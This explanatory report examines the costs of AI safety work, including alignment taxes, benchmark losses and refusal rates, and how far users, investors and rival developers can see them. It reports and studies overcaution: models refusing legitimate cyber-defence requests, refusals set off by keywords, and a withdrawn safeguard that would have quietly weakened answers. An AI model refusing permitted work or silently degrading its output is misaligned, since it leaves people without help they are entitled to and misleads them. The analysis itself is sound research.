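# How visible the costs of AI safety are to users, investors and rival developers

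## What safety costs a developer, and what it means for a cost to be visible

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train large AI models and sell access to them to individuals and to businesses that build products on them. They also work to keep the models from causing harm by training them to decline dangerous requests, testing them for hazardous abilities before release, and filtering what users ask and what the models answer. A safety cost is anything a developer gives up to do this work, whether capability, sales, time, computing power, staff or money.

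People outside the company see some of these costs immediately and others hardly at all. When a model refuses a harmless question, the customer knows within seconds and can take the question to another supplier. If the developer halves the computing power it gives to safety research, no customer notices. Judging how competition affects safety therefore requires knowing what the costs are and who can see them.

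### The alignment tax and its kinds

Alignment means getting an AI system to do what people intend. The alignment tax is the extra cost of an aligned system compared with an otherwise similar unaligned one. The online forum LessWrong warns in its entry on the term that "tax" can mislead, because it covers developers' time, computing power and lost performance as well as money. The entry describes two extremes. If the tax is zero, nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned version. If alignment destroys everything useful about the system, the choice is between an unaligned AI and none. Actual systems fall somewhere between, and the entry credits the alignment researcher Paul Christiano with two responses, which are to find developers willing to pay the tax or to reduce it until developers are willing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), on the race to build artificial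 general intelligence, uses the phrase slightly differently, for a burden of computation and time that slows development, and leaves out lost performance.

*Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, which Jan Leike wrote while he worked on alignment at OpenAI, gives the standard breakdown. A model has a performance tax on a capability if it scores lower than its unaligned counterpart. A developer can also express this tax as the extra computing power needed to make up the loss. When OpenAI trained the first InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 taught to follow instructions, scores fell on some standard tests of question answering and translation. Mixing ordinary training text back into the process recovered most of the loss. The tax can also be negative. Human raters on average preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the original GPT-3 with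 175 billion, even when the larger model had worked examples in its prompt.

A development tax is the effort and expense of the alignment work itself, including researchers' time, computing power and payment for the people who rate answers. Leike made an admittedly rough guess that InstructGPT cost 5 to 20% as much to develop as GPT-3. He thought most of that cost would not grow with model size, though a more expensive model might justify a larger alignment team.

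A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time between having a raw pretrained model and having one aligned well enough to release. Developers collect prompts and demonstrations, run several rounds of training, and then have people evaluate the model, and each step tends to need debugging. This process took about nine months for GPT-3. By the time Leike wrote, OpenAI could reuse enough code and data to finish in three months, but he expected more capable models to need new techniques and the saving not to last. All these figures date from around the time of the first ChatGPT and are no guide to today's budgets.

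A developer incurs most of the development tax once per model. Safeguards, the measures that limit what a deployed model will do, can add a cost to every request for as long as the product runs. A common safeguard is a classifier, a separate model that checks requests or answers and blocks or redirects those it flags. *ALIGNBEAM* (2026) reports how much safeguards slowed small research models. Its method, which steers a model's output during generation, raised the time per answer from 3.3 to 16.9 seconds on one model of 8 billion parameters. The classifier LlamaGuard slowed models by a comparable factor. A faster setting of the method kept about 80% of the safety at about twice the original time. These ratios are not a reliable guide to commercial services, where the classifier is likely to be far smaller than the model it guards.

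Some safety costs can't be detected by examining a developer's models. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) count the revenue a company loses by declining to build a lucrative system, such as a facial recognition product that might undermine civil liberties. They also count the loss of a first-mover advantage, which includes patents, early access to scarce data and talent, and customers who find it a nuisance to switch. They concede that this advantage may not exist in AI, since late entrants can free-ride on the leader's research and often come out ahead.

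In *Three kinds of competitiveness*, Kokotajlo (2020) makes a similar division based on how a system compares with its rivals. A system is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as they do, cost-competitive if it costs no more to build and run, and date-competitive if it arrives no later, or not much later. Which of these matters depends on the race. When early arrival decides everything, a system that is twice as capable at half the price still loses if it takes 100 days longer to build.

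### Users, investors and rivals

Three groups outside the company act on the safety costs they can see. Users choose which products to use, investors decide whether to supply capital, and rival developers decide how fast to go and how careful to be. The developer suffers a competitive penalty when any of these groups responds to a safety cost in a way that shifts customers, capital, staff or position from the developer to its rivals.

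Leike thought business users who call a model through a programming interface were especially quick to leave, because they can switch so easily. He thought even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive, since a developer that is 10% more expensive than a competitor could lose many customers in the long run.

Users and investors often read the same announcements. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Anthropic told customers its new release would bring 85% fewer safety interventions on medical and biology questions, and that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. The company may have been a week away from publishing the prospectus for its stock market listing. Users can expect less annoyance, and investors can infer that the earlier safeguards had been costing the company something.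 Neither group can tell from the numbers whether the new safeguards are weaker or just more accurate.

In the race to the bottom that Askell and colleagues describe, one company cuts its safety work to move faster, its rivals expect to fall behind, and they cut theirs to catch up. This can happen even if no company sees what the others spend on safety, because each can act on what it expects them to spend. So if rivals cannot see that a developer is being cautious, they may not be cautious in return.

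### Detecting a cost, attributing it and comparing it

People can notice a cost and still misread it, so it helps to ask separately whether an observer can detect it, attribute the loss or delay to a safety measure rather than some other cause, and compare the cost with what other developers bear.

Suppose a developer releases a model a month late because its safety testers asked for more time. Outsiders can notice the delay only if they have some idea of the original date. If the company announced that date, everyone can see how late the release was. Otherwise, users see an ordinary launch, while an investor who was shown the internal schedule can tell that it slipped. A rival probably knows more than users but less than that investor, since it has to rely on gossip and a guess based on its own timetable.

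It is harder to tell whether safety caused a delay. A shortage of chips, a failed training run or a marketing calendar can also delay a release by a month. The developer may be right to say it spent the month on safety, but a company with a faulty product has a reason to say so too. Even an honest insider would struggle to separate the time spent on safety from the rest. The steps Leike lists between the raw model and the released one make the model both safer and useful enough to sell, so some of what looks like a safety delay is ordinary product development.

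An observer needs a baseline to judge how much a month matters. An extra month adds about 11% to a nine-month process and a third to a three-month one, so an outsider who has heard only "a month" cannot tell whether the developer's burden is heavy or light. A rival's punctual launch doesn't settle the question either, because the rival may have started its tests earlier, run them faster or skipped them. When observers cannot see something directly, they use a proxy, which is something observable that stands in for it. For example, people estimate a company's research effort from its publications.

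A cost can pass two of these tests and fail the other. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with conservative safeguards that blocked some legitimate uses. Its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer safeguards, and more people adopted them. Users could detect the restrictions and try the same prompt on the other products, but nobody could establish how much of the difference in adoption came from the safeguards. Leike offers the case as an example of a performance tax, but says it is only a correlation because the products differed in several other ways.

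### Seeing the cost without seeing the protection

A refusal is a model declining a task for safety or policy reasons, and an over-refusal is a refusal of a harmless request. Users notice an over-refusal immediately, but they don't see the harm that the same safeguard prevents, because it never happens and would often have affected someone else.

Users can notice a safety classifier's mistakes far more easily than its benefits. In an invented example, a user sends a model 20 requests a day, about 7,300 a year, and a classifier wrongly blocks one in 500. That user meets about 15 over-refusals a year. The classifier also halves the chance that a request leads to serious harm, from two in ten million to one in ten million. The user would wait an average of about 700 years for one such harm without the classifier and about 1,400 years with it, so they could not tell from personal experience that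 it works.

The developer is better placed to measure those rates. At 100 million requests a day, they come to 20 or 10 harms a day, which it could count if it could recognise them. But even the developer has no count for a catastrophe that has never happened. Askell and colleagues point out that companies may be over-confident about systems they cannot interpret, and so may under-invest in safety.

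Economists classify a product's qualities by when buyers can judge them. *Advertising as Information* (Nelson, 1974) restates a distinction Nelson drew in 1970 between search qualities, such as the style of a dress, which a buyer can determine by inspection before purchase, and experience qualities, such as the taste of a brand of tinned tuna, which a buyer discovers only in use. The buyer's main control over experience qualities is to stop buying the product. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence qualities, which remain "expensive to judge even after purchase". *Credence Services* (Lantzy, Stewart and Hamilton, 2014), which quotes that definition, illustrates all three with a restaurant dish. The diner can check the price beforehand and judge the taste by eating, but cannot verify even afterwards that the ingredients were organic.

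Access to a language model, like most products, combines search, experience and credence qualities. The price is a search quality. Speed and readiness to refuse are experience qualities, which a week of use reveals. Protection from rare harm is a credence quality, because a user who has not been harmed cannot tell whether a safeguard prevented harm or there was no threat. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) also classes paid language-model services as credence goods, but for a simpler reason, that customers cannot easily check the quality or quantity of what they pay for. One precedent it cites is the car industry's falsified emissions data, which no owner could have detected by driving.

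Learning from use is slow even where it is possible. In an experiment reported in *When Life Gives You AI* (2026), participants chose whether to rely on AI systems of hidden quality, some of them bad. They adjusted in the right direction over time, but still used AI too little when bad systems were rare and too much when they were common. Partial disclosure helped them avoid the bad systems. These participants could learn from their results, but rare harms give users almost no results to learn from, so disclosure matters more for those harms.

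Customers find it harder to detect too little AI safety than too little car repair, the textbook example of a credence good. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, note that the customer can typically judge afterwards whether a repair was sufficient but not whether it was necessary. The seller is therefore tempted to do unnecessary repairs, since a customer whose car still does not run will notice that too little was done. An AI model with too few safeguards still runs well, and users may even prefer it because it refuses less. Developers are tempted to provide too little protection because the shortfall shows only if the rare harm occurs.

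Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, show that a market can keep sellers of credence goods honest under certain conditions, one of which is that buyers can either verify which treatment they received or rely on a liability rule to protect them from an inadequate one. Both protections are weak for AI safeguards. Users have few ways to check what a developer is running. Askell and colleagues observe that a company cannot pay out more than it has, so liability may lead it to give too little weight to the largest disasters. Many of the people a safeguard protects are also not customers, so they cannot withhold a purchase.

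A provider may underinvest in safety even when buyers can see how much safety work it has done. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that sells a language model to competing firms, such as travel agencies whose booking chatbot might give a customer bad legal advice. The firms pay for such accidents. Each firm's cost per unit of output is a + b/n^β, where n is the effective amount of safety training data, a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b sets the size of the extra cost from imperfect training, and β sets how fast more data reduces that extra cost. The firms know how much safety training the provider has done when they bargain over the access fee. The provider may still invest less than would maximise the industry's total profit, because the fee returns to it only part of the value its safety work creates. The model covers lower-impact errors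 and excludes catastrophic risks.

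## Measuring lost capability on benchmarks and leaderboards

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, and a leaderboard ranks models by their scores. Anyone can read these scores, but a low score alone doesn't show that safety work reduced the model's capability. To measure that loss, an evaluator has to run the same model with and without the safety measure on the same tests, under the same conditions, and check that the gap in scores is larger than chance would produce.

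### InstructGPT and its repair

OpenAI had both versions of the model when it trained InstructGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, compared GPT-3 with two versions trained on human feedback, a method in which people rank a model's answers and an algorithm pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. One version received only this training. The other also had ordinary training text mixed back in. These are the scores of the largest models, with worked examples in the prompt (each test has its own scale):

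| Test | GPT-3 | Feedback only | Feedback plus ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | 69.75 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 35.27 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.93 | 26.58 | 36.76 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The repair looks nearly complete here, but it was weaker when the prompt contained no worked examples. Without them, the DROP score fell from 27.53 to 13.08 and recovered only to 15.23, so the size of the remaining loss depended on how the tester wrote the prompt.

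OpenAI recovered some of the lost performance by mixing ordinary text into the training, but the amount it settled on doubled the training time. A simpler remedy, penalising the model more heavily for drifting from its starting point, failed on a smaller model even at 100 times the default strength.

None of these losses is due to safety alone, because the same training taught the model to follow instructions and be useful. The training also raised some scores. On RTE, a test of whether one statement follows from another, the largest model's score rose from 61.4% to 71.1% with feedback alone and to 76.5% with ordinary text added to the training.

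Researchers outside OpenAI could repeat this kind of comparison once they had open models. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) tested OpenLLaMA-3B on common-sense questions and reading comprehension before and after human-feedback training. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), merging models (combining their parameters) was the most effective remedy in that study. The survey also reports that a slight loss tends to remain after such remedies.

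### Reasoning models after safety training

Reasoning models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, and safety training can disturb those steps. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, started from an open reasoning model, s1.1-32B, and trained it for five passes over 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. They did this with two sets of examples. DirectRefusal gives a short, fixed thought and then refuses, while SafeChain reasons at length first. The team then tested competition mathematics (AIME24 and MATH500) and graduate-level science (GPQA), and counted how often each model gave a harmful answer to 1,000 harmful prompts. All figures are percentages:

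| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.7 |
| Reasoning model | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.4 |
| After SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.8 |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.8 |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model worse at reasoning than it had been before its reasoning training. SafeChain reduced the model's reasoning ability much less, but it was also much less effective at preventing harmful answers.

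Not all the SafeChain losses clearly exceed noise. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is roughly √(p(1 − p)/n). If two runs are independent, the standard error of the gap between their scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. AIME24 has only 30 questions, so the ten-point fall is a difference of three questions, with a standard error of about 12 points. On GPQA, where the scores correspond to 198 questions, the fall is 7.1 points and the standard error is 5.0. On MATH500, the fall is 4.2 points and the standard error is 1.9, which makes the smallest of the three losses the best supported and the only one more than twice its standard error. Both models answered the same questions, so a question-by-question comparison would usually be more precise.

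Huang and colleagues repeated the GPQA test on two other reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B lost 15.2 points after DirectRefusal but only one point, or two questions, after SafeChain. The team suspects the second loss was small because SafeChain's examples came from a larger DeepSeek model and so resembled the smaller model's own output. But SafeChain reduced harmful answers only from 50.7% to 42.1%. It had the worst result on LIMO32B, which lost eight points on GPQA while its harmful answers rose from 29.5% to 30.5%. A measured loss of capability is therefore not evidence that safety training made a model safer.

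The experiment shows what crude safety training can do, but it probably overstates how much capability a careful developer would lose. Each training run took 10 to 15 minutes on eight chips, and the team calls its procedure a simplified version of the real one. Other researchers have since tried gentler methods. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes two. One filters safety examples from an existing reasoning model's output, and the other freezes the parameters that matter most for reasoning. The paper also cites a finding that shorter reasoning in the safety examples gives a better trade-off, which is hard to reconcile with the damage DirectRefusal did.

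### Why the loss differs between tasks and can be negative

SafeChain reported that its data improved reasoning on some benchmarks, but Huang and colleagues could not reproduce this. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) did find some gains when it compared base models with versions trained by different alignment methods on eight kinds of task, from mathematics to role-play. Llama-3.2-3B averaged 6.33 before alignment. A method called SimPO raised its score to 6.62, PPO (the algorithm behind InstructGPT) lowered it to 6.23, and ORPO lowered it to 2.12. On SmolLM-3B, only PPO raised the score, from 4.84 to 4.94. SimPO gave the worst result, 4.59, and ORPO lowered the score by just 0.14. Llama's collapse under ORPO looks like a failure of that one combination of method and model, and averaging it into a general estimate of how much capability alignment removes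 would be a mistake.

Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, offers a geometric account of why results vary. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, or points in a space with many dimensions. Young assumes that safety corresponds to one direction in that space and each skill to another. The tax rate on a skill is the squared cosine of the angle between the two directions. At 90 degrees the rate is zero, and training can improve safety without affecting the skill. At 60 degrees the rate is 0.25. If training can move the model's representations by at most a distance B, the largest safety gain that leaves the skill unchanged is then B√(1 − 0.25), or about 87% of the gain possible if the developer ignored the skill.

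Squaring removes the sign, so a skill that improves along with safety can have the same rate as one that suffers from it. The rate measures how entangled the skill is with safety, and Young's fuller equations allow for a negative tax. Young also predicts that overlap should shrink as models grow if it arises only because a small model has to pack many features into too few dimensions, but not if it comes from the tasks themselves. A developer could check this by plotting the loss on each task against model size. Young derives these results mathematically and does not test them on real models.

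Even a before-and-after comparison can mislead if the training did several things at once. *SAVeR²* (2026), which proposes a method for making reasoning models safer, defines the safety tax as the drop in reasoning performance from the same model before safety alignment, and claims that this definition attributes the loss directly to safety alignment. But suppose a developer adds mathematics practice to its safety training, and the practice raises the score by five points while the refusal examples lower it by three. Under this definition there is no tax, although the model would have scored three points higher without the refusal examples. To isolate the effect of the refusal examples, the developer would need to compare the model with one that had the same mathematics practice but no refusal examples.

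### Who has the comparison model

All these experiments used models whose parameters the researchers could download or already owned. Customers of a commercial model usually get only the finished version. They can compare it with its predecessor or a rival's model, but those differ in size, training data and much else, so customers can't attribute a gap in performance to safety measures.

Developers do have versions of their models without safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions a "helpful-only" version that exists during training and has no safeguards. It also says that Anthropic lets some external evaluators test the model with harmlessness training, without it, or both, as part of its risk assessments. A board member could ask for the same comparison on ordinary commercial tasks.

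Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are a partial exception to the rule. Anthropic released them on 1 September 2026 as two configurations of one model with identical parameters. Anyone can use Fable, which has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos relaxes some of those safeguards for vetted people and organisations. Because only the safeguards differ, they must account for any reliable difference between the two on the same test.

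Comparing the two configurations still leaves a lot unmeasured. Both went through the same safety training, so the comparison cannot show how much capability that training removed. The system card is also inconsistent about Mythos, describing it in one place as having more permissive safeguards and in another as having none. If some remain, the gap between Fable and Mythos understates the capability lost to the full set of safeguards. Anthropic also chose which configuration to evaluate according to context, so a given test may not have scores for both. Outsiders cannot easily fill the gaps. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a 2026 article in the newsletter The Batch, noted that independent evaluators could test only Fable 5 from the previous pair, because Anthropic had not released Mythos 5 publicly.

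### How leaderboards count refused questions

When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, Anthropic's own apps fall back to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. The API, which most evaluators use, returns a refusal unless the evaluator has switched the fallback on. The evaluator then has to decide whether to credit Fable with the weaker model's answer, count the question as failed, or leave it out.

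In *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the model-testing company Vals AI scored the same runs two ways. The model scored 22.90% on SRE Bench when fallback answers counted, and 10.69% when those tasks were marked as failures. The fallback models, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, helped on 195 of the 262 tasks.

A score of 22.90% is 60 tasks and 10.69% is 28, so Fable solved 28 of the 67 tasks it handled alone, or 42%. With help from the fallback models, it solved 32 of the other 195, or 16%. The 12-point gap between the published scores is therefore the amount the fallback recovered. Calculating how much the safeguard lowered the score would require the unguarded model's results on the 195 flagged tasks. If the unguarded model also solved 42% of those, the safeguard would lower the score a customer gets by about 19 points with the fallback on and about 31 with it off. If the flagged tasks are harder than the rest,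 the loss would be smaller.

Broad averages conceal this kind of loss. On the Vals Index, which combines several benchmarks, the choice of scoring method lowered Fable 5.1's result only from 67.87% to 66.85%. The contrast between the index and an individual test was sharper for Fable 5 in June. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company used Opus 4.8 as a fallback because the interface refused so often, especially on biology and cybersecurity. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, scoring the refusals as failures took 0.22 points off the overall index but cut the GPQA result from 93.18% to 55.56% and dropped the model from second to 94th on that test. A law firm could ignore that drop, but a biotechnology company that read only the index would not know about it.

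Artificial Analysis (2026), which publishes a widely read Intelligence Index, gave Fable 5 a single score that included the roughly 8% of tasks it passed to Opus 4.8. Fable ranked first with 64.9, about five points ahead of the best model from any other developer. It also set a record of 53% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, with 9% of them redirected to Opus. If Opus answered every redirected question correctly, Fable's own correct answers would make up 44% of the exam, below the roughly 46% that Opus scored alone. If Opus did no better on those questions than on the rest, the figure would be about 49% and Fable would still lead.

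The same issue affects Claude Opus 5.5, which Artificial Analysis lists as "max with fallback" with a score of 58 for the combination of models. The score is a fair guide for customers who will use the same combination, but readers can infer little about Opus 5.5 alone unless they also know how many tasks it passed on. A single point can decide the order at the top. In July 2026, *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reported index scores of 61 for Opus 5, 60 for Fable 5 with fallback and 59 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* acknowledges that questions blocked by every available interface may lower a proprietary model's score, but calls the effect immaterial. This claim is more plausible when another model answers most of the blocked questions.

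Long tasks are hard to score under any rule because a model can refuse partway through. LatchBio, which tests models on biological data, found that on several of its benchmarks most of Fable 5.1's refusals came after the model had started its analysis, typically after four commands. If another model finishes the task, the result reflects the work of both.

Agents' Last Exam, a test of long practical tasks, compared Fable 5 with other models only on tasks that never triggered a safeguard. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of them, close to GPT-5.5's 23.8% and well above Opus 4.8's 15.8%. This is a cleaner measure of the model, but it leaves out the tasks where the safeguards made the model less useful to customers.

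Sometimes a safety policy prevents a model from being scored. ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of abstract reasoning tests, declined to run its verified evaluation of Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept the private test questions for 30 days. All these methods also work only if evaluators can tell when a safeguard has acted. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, describes how Anthropic withdrew, within 48 hours, a safeguard that would have weakened some answers without the user's knowledge.

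### Converting a lower score into extra computing

A loss of seven points on GPQA means little to someone setting a budget. The extra computing needed to recover those points is easier to price. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* gives the example of best-of-n sampling, in which the model produces n answers and the system keeps the best. If a model always needs best-of-2 to make up the loss, it produces two answers instead of one, so the alignment tax is 100%.

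Leike's other example is a model that needs best-of-4 on 10% of tasks, for which he calculates a tax of 4 × 10% = 40%. This counts all four answers as extra, but the unaligned model would have produced one of them anyway. Out of 100 tasks, 90 need one answer each and ten need four, which makes 130 answers instead of 100, a tax of 30%. The method Leike uses here would also give a tax of 200% for best-of-2 on every task, but his own figure for that case is 100%.

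The DirectRefusal model answered 35.35% of GPQA questions correctly, down from 58.59% before safety training. Suppose it had the same chance of success on every question, its attempts were independent, and a perfect judge always picked out a correct answer when there was one. With two attempts per question, it would succeed with probability 1 − 0.6465², or 58.2%, almost exactly its original score. On these assumptions, the model needs about twice as many attempts to match that score, a tax of about 100%. Leike thought a 10% tax might already be prohibitive in a competitive market.

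The real figure would be higher. Some questions are beyond the model however often it tries, and picking the right answer from several is itself difficult, especially when nobody can check it automatically. The conversion also fails for safeguards that block requests outright. If a classifier refuses the same request every time, no number of attempts recovers the answer. (The classifier's own running cost is a separate item.)

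### Other things that move a score

An evaluator who has both versions of a model can still mismeasure the lost capability by changing something else between the tests. A large source of error is the harness, the software that presents tasks to a model, passes on its actions and manages what it remembers of earlier steps. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the same model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize Foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI.

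That gap of 37 points could hide any modest loss of capability from a safeguard. If a safeguard lowers a model's score by five points, but someone tests the unguarded version on the standard harness and the guarded one on the more favourable harness, the safeguard would appear to have raised the score by about 32 points. Using the favourable harness for both would not help much, because scores there reach 99.9%, and two versions could score the same but still differ on harder work.

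A model's score also depends on its effort setting, which controls how much it reasons before answering. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 5 scored from 76.7% to 89.8% on Vibe Code Bench, a coding test, depending on that setting. Leaderboard operators also change their tests. Opus 5 had 61 points on the Intelligence Index in July 2026, but Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* later listed it at 44, after the company had revised the set of tests. Someone comparing the two numbers might wrongly conclude that Anthropic had sacrificed 17 points to tighter safeguards.

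## Measuring refusals and what users do about them

Published rates for how often AI models refuse harmless requests run from 0.02% to over 40%. The extremes are compatible because the rate depends on which requests the evaluator sends, what counts as a refusal, and whether the test covers only the model or also the filters around it. The rate doesn't measure how much users mind refusals or whether they leave because of them.

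### How evaluators measure over-refusal

One way to measure refusals is to send a model harmless prompts that look risky and count how many it refuses. The benchmark *OR-Bench* (2024) does this on a large scale, so it uses language models to decide which prompts are harmless. *OR-Bench* found that these judges reacted to keywords. A judge might label a question about which stock-trading methods are illegal as toxic because it contains the word "illegal". *OR-Bench* checked doubtful prompts by having a model answer them and looking at whether the answers were harmful. It used a model without moderation because a safety-trained one would have refused to answer.

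The evaluator also has to recognise a refusal. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) describes three ways to do this: searching for set phrases, running a classifier trained on refusals, or asking a general model to judge. These methods can give different results for the same answer. If a model writes "I can't give legal advice, but" and then explains the law, a phrase search may count the answer as a refusal even though the user got what they wanted.

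Logs of real use show how often people run into refusals, without relying on invented prompts. But a log doesn't record whether the person asking meant well, so researchers need a setting where they already know that. In a third method, researchers show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which they prefer. Unlike the other two methods, this measures how much users dislike a refusal.

Lipphardt et al. (2026) found that major commercial models were consistently moderated more strictly on their websites than through their programming interfaces (APIs). An evaluator who tests through the API may therefore underestimate how much moderation ordinary users experience.

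Outsiders can at least track changes by sending the same prompts repeatedly. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) did this for models from OpenAI and DeepSeek on more than 400 social issues. Their system detected changes in company policy, including some the companies had not announced.

### The rates developers publish

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports that the model refused 0.02% of harmless requests on sensitive topics, such as the safe handling of weapons, compared with 0.15% for the earlier Sonnet 4. The margins of error are 0.04 and 0.10 percentage points, so the two ranges barely overlap, and Anthropic describes the difference as within the margin of error. On requests that broke Anthropic's rules, the rate of harmless responses rose from 98.22% to 99.29%, a statistically significant gain.

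The rate of one refusal in 5,000 (0.02%) comes from an easy test. Each conversation was a single message in English, and Anthropic acknowledges that the test is close to saturated, meaning that models do so well on it that their scores barely differ. The rate also excludes requests wrongly blocked by the commercial product's safety classifiers, because Anthropic ran the test without them. Those classifiers block requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* warns customers that they occasionally block legitimate ones.

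Over-refusal has not fallen steadily since then. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 includes results from cybersecurity tests in Claude Code, the company's programming tool. The model refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but it also refused more harmless ones.

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that the model's safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average, and that it had tuned them conservatively enough to catch some harmless requests. This figure differs from an over-refusal rate because it includes requests that Anthropic was right to flag and requests that went to a weaker model instead of being refused.

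The 5% figure for Fable and the 0.02% figure for Sonnet 4.5 also can't be compared directly, because the first counts sessions with any intervention and the second counts single requests with a mistaken one. Suppose a session contains 20 requests, each with the same independent chance of triggering a safeguard. If 5% of sessions are affected, the chance per request is 1 − 0.95^(1/20), or about 0.26%.

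Users can set off a safeguard without typing anything risky. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, the checks on Claude Opus 5 cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and connected tools. Cybersecurity requests fall back to a weaker model less often on Opus 5 than on Fable 5, according to the same article.

Anthropic has since loosened its policy as well. According to its card for Fable 5.1, users can look for vulnerabilities in source code, as they can with Opus 5, but Anthropic otherwise aims to block the same risky exchanges as on Fable 5. Cybersecurity customers will therefore see fewer interventions, even if the classifiers are no more accurate than before.

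### Refusals in a cyber-defence competition

An average refusal rate can be much lower than the rate for people whose work resembles misuse. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) describes a study by Scale, an AI data and evaluation company, of 2,390 interactions from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which students defend live systems against professional attackers. Every request came from a defender, but the models refused 12.2% of them outright, and some of the other answers were too vague to act on.

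The refusal rate varied with the task, from 43.8% for system hardening (making a system more difficult to break into) to 34.3% for analysing malware, 22.7% for assessing vulnerabilities and 18.9% for responding to incidents. Nobody was refused help with reading logs, which involves few words associated with attacks. Requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" were 2.72 times as likely to be refused. *OR-Bench* found the same sensitivity to keywords in its judges, so an automated judge may miss the over-refusals it is supposed to count.

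Students who explained that they were authorised were refused more often. When the researchers rewrote prompts to remove phrases such as "I'm on the blue team", refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. An attacker can type such phrases too, so a developer might not want a model to rely on them, but here they seem to have made the model more likely to refuse. Campbell proposes that developers treat authorisation as a separate signal in the system instead of text in a prompt. Anthropic's programme for giving vetted organisations a less restricted model is one version of this.

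Whether all these refusals were mistakes depends on how a mistake is defined. Every student was a defender, but the model saw only the text, and an attacker could have sent some of the same requests. A developer that wants to refuse attackers must sometimes refuse defenders too, unless it can tell them apart by other means. The 43.8% accurately measures what defenders lost on that task, but it is an upper limit on the loss that a better-calibrated model could avoid without helping attackers.

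Campbell also argues that attackers face no equivalent constraint. This is true of attackers who use models without safeguards, but attackers who use the same commercial models face the same refusals.

### How people vote when a model refuses

The most detailed evidence on users' reactions comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where a visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two models and picks the better one or declares a tie. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 of these comparisons, each a single exchange. He labelled 3,500 answers by hand and used them to train a classifier, which sorted the rest with about 88% accuracy.

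Pasch separates ethical refusals, which cite safety, law or morality, from technical refusals, in which the model lacks the information or ability to help. He also separates refusals from disclaimers, where the model states a reservation but still attempts the task. All figures are percentages:

| Type of answer | Win | Loss | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36 | 33 | 31 |
| Ethical disclaimer | 38 | 34 | 28 |
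| Technical disclaimer | 30 | 39 | 31 |
| Technical refusal | 16 | 46 | 39 |
| Ethical refusal | 8 | 51 | 41 |

Ethical refusals rarely win, and they win only 4% of the time when the other model gives an ordinary answer. The high share of ties presumably comes from prompts that both models refused. After Pasch adjusted for the models involved and for the length and relevance of their answers, an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by about 37 percentage points and a technical refusal by about 21.

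Voters were only slightly more likely to prefer a refusal when it had an obvious justification. Pasch ran the refused prompts through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags content such as violence, hate and illegal activity. The tool left 70% of them unflagged, including jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Ethical refusals won 7% of the time on unflagged prompts and 11% on flagged ones, rising to 15% when the prompt concerned illegal activity.

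How a model refuses affects how users rate it. Among ethical refusals, an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a gain of about nine points in win rate. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 people rated 3,840 pairs of prompts and answers. Partial compliance, in which the model gives general information but leaves out the details someone could act on, cut negative perceptions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. The user's actual motive hardly affected the ratings.

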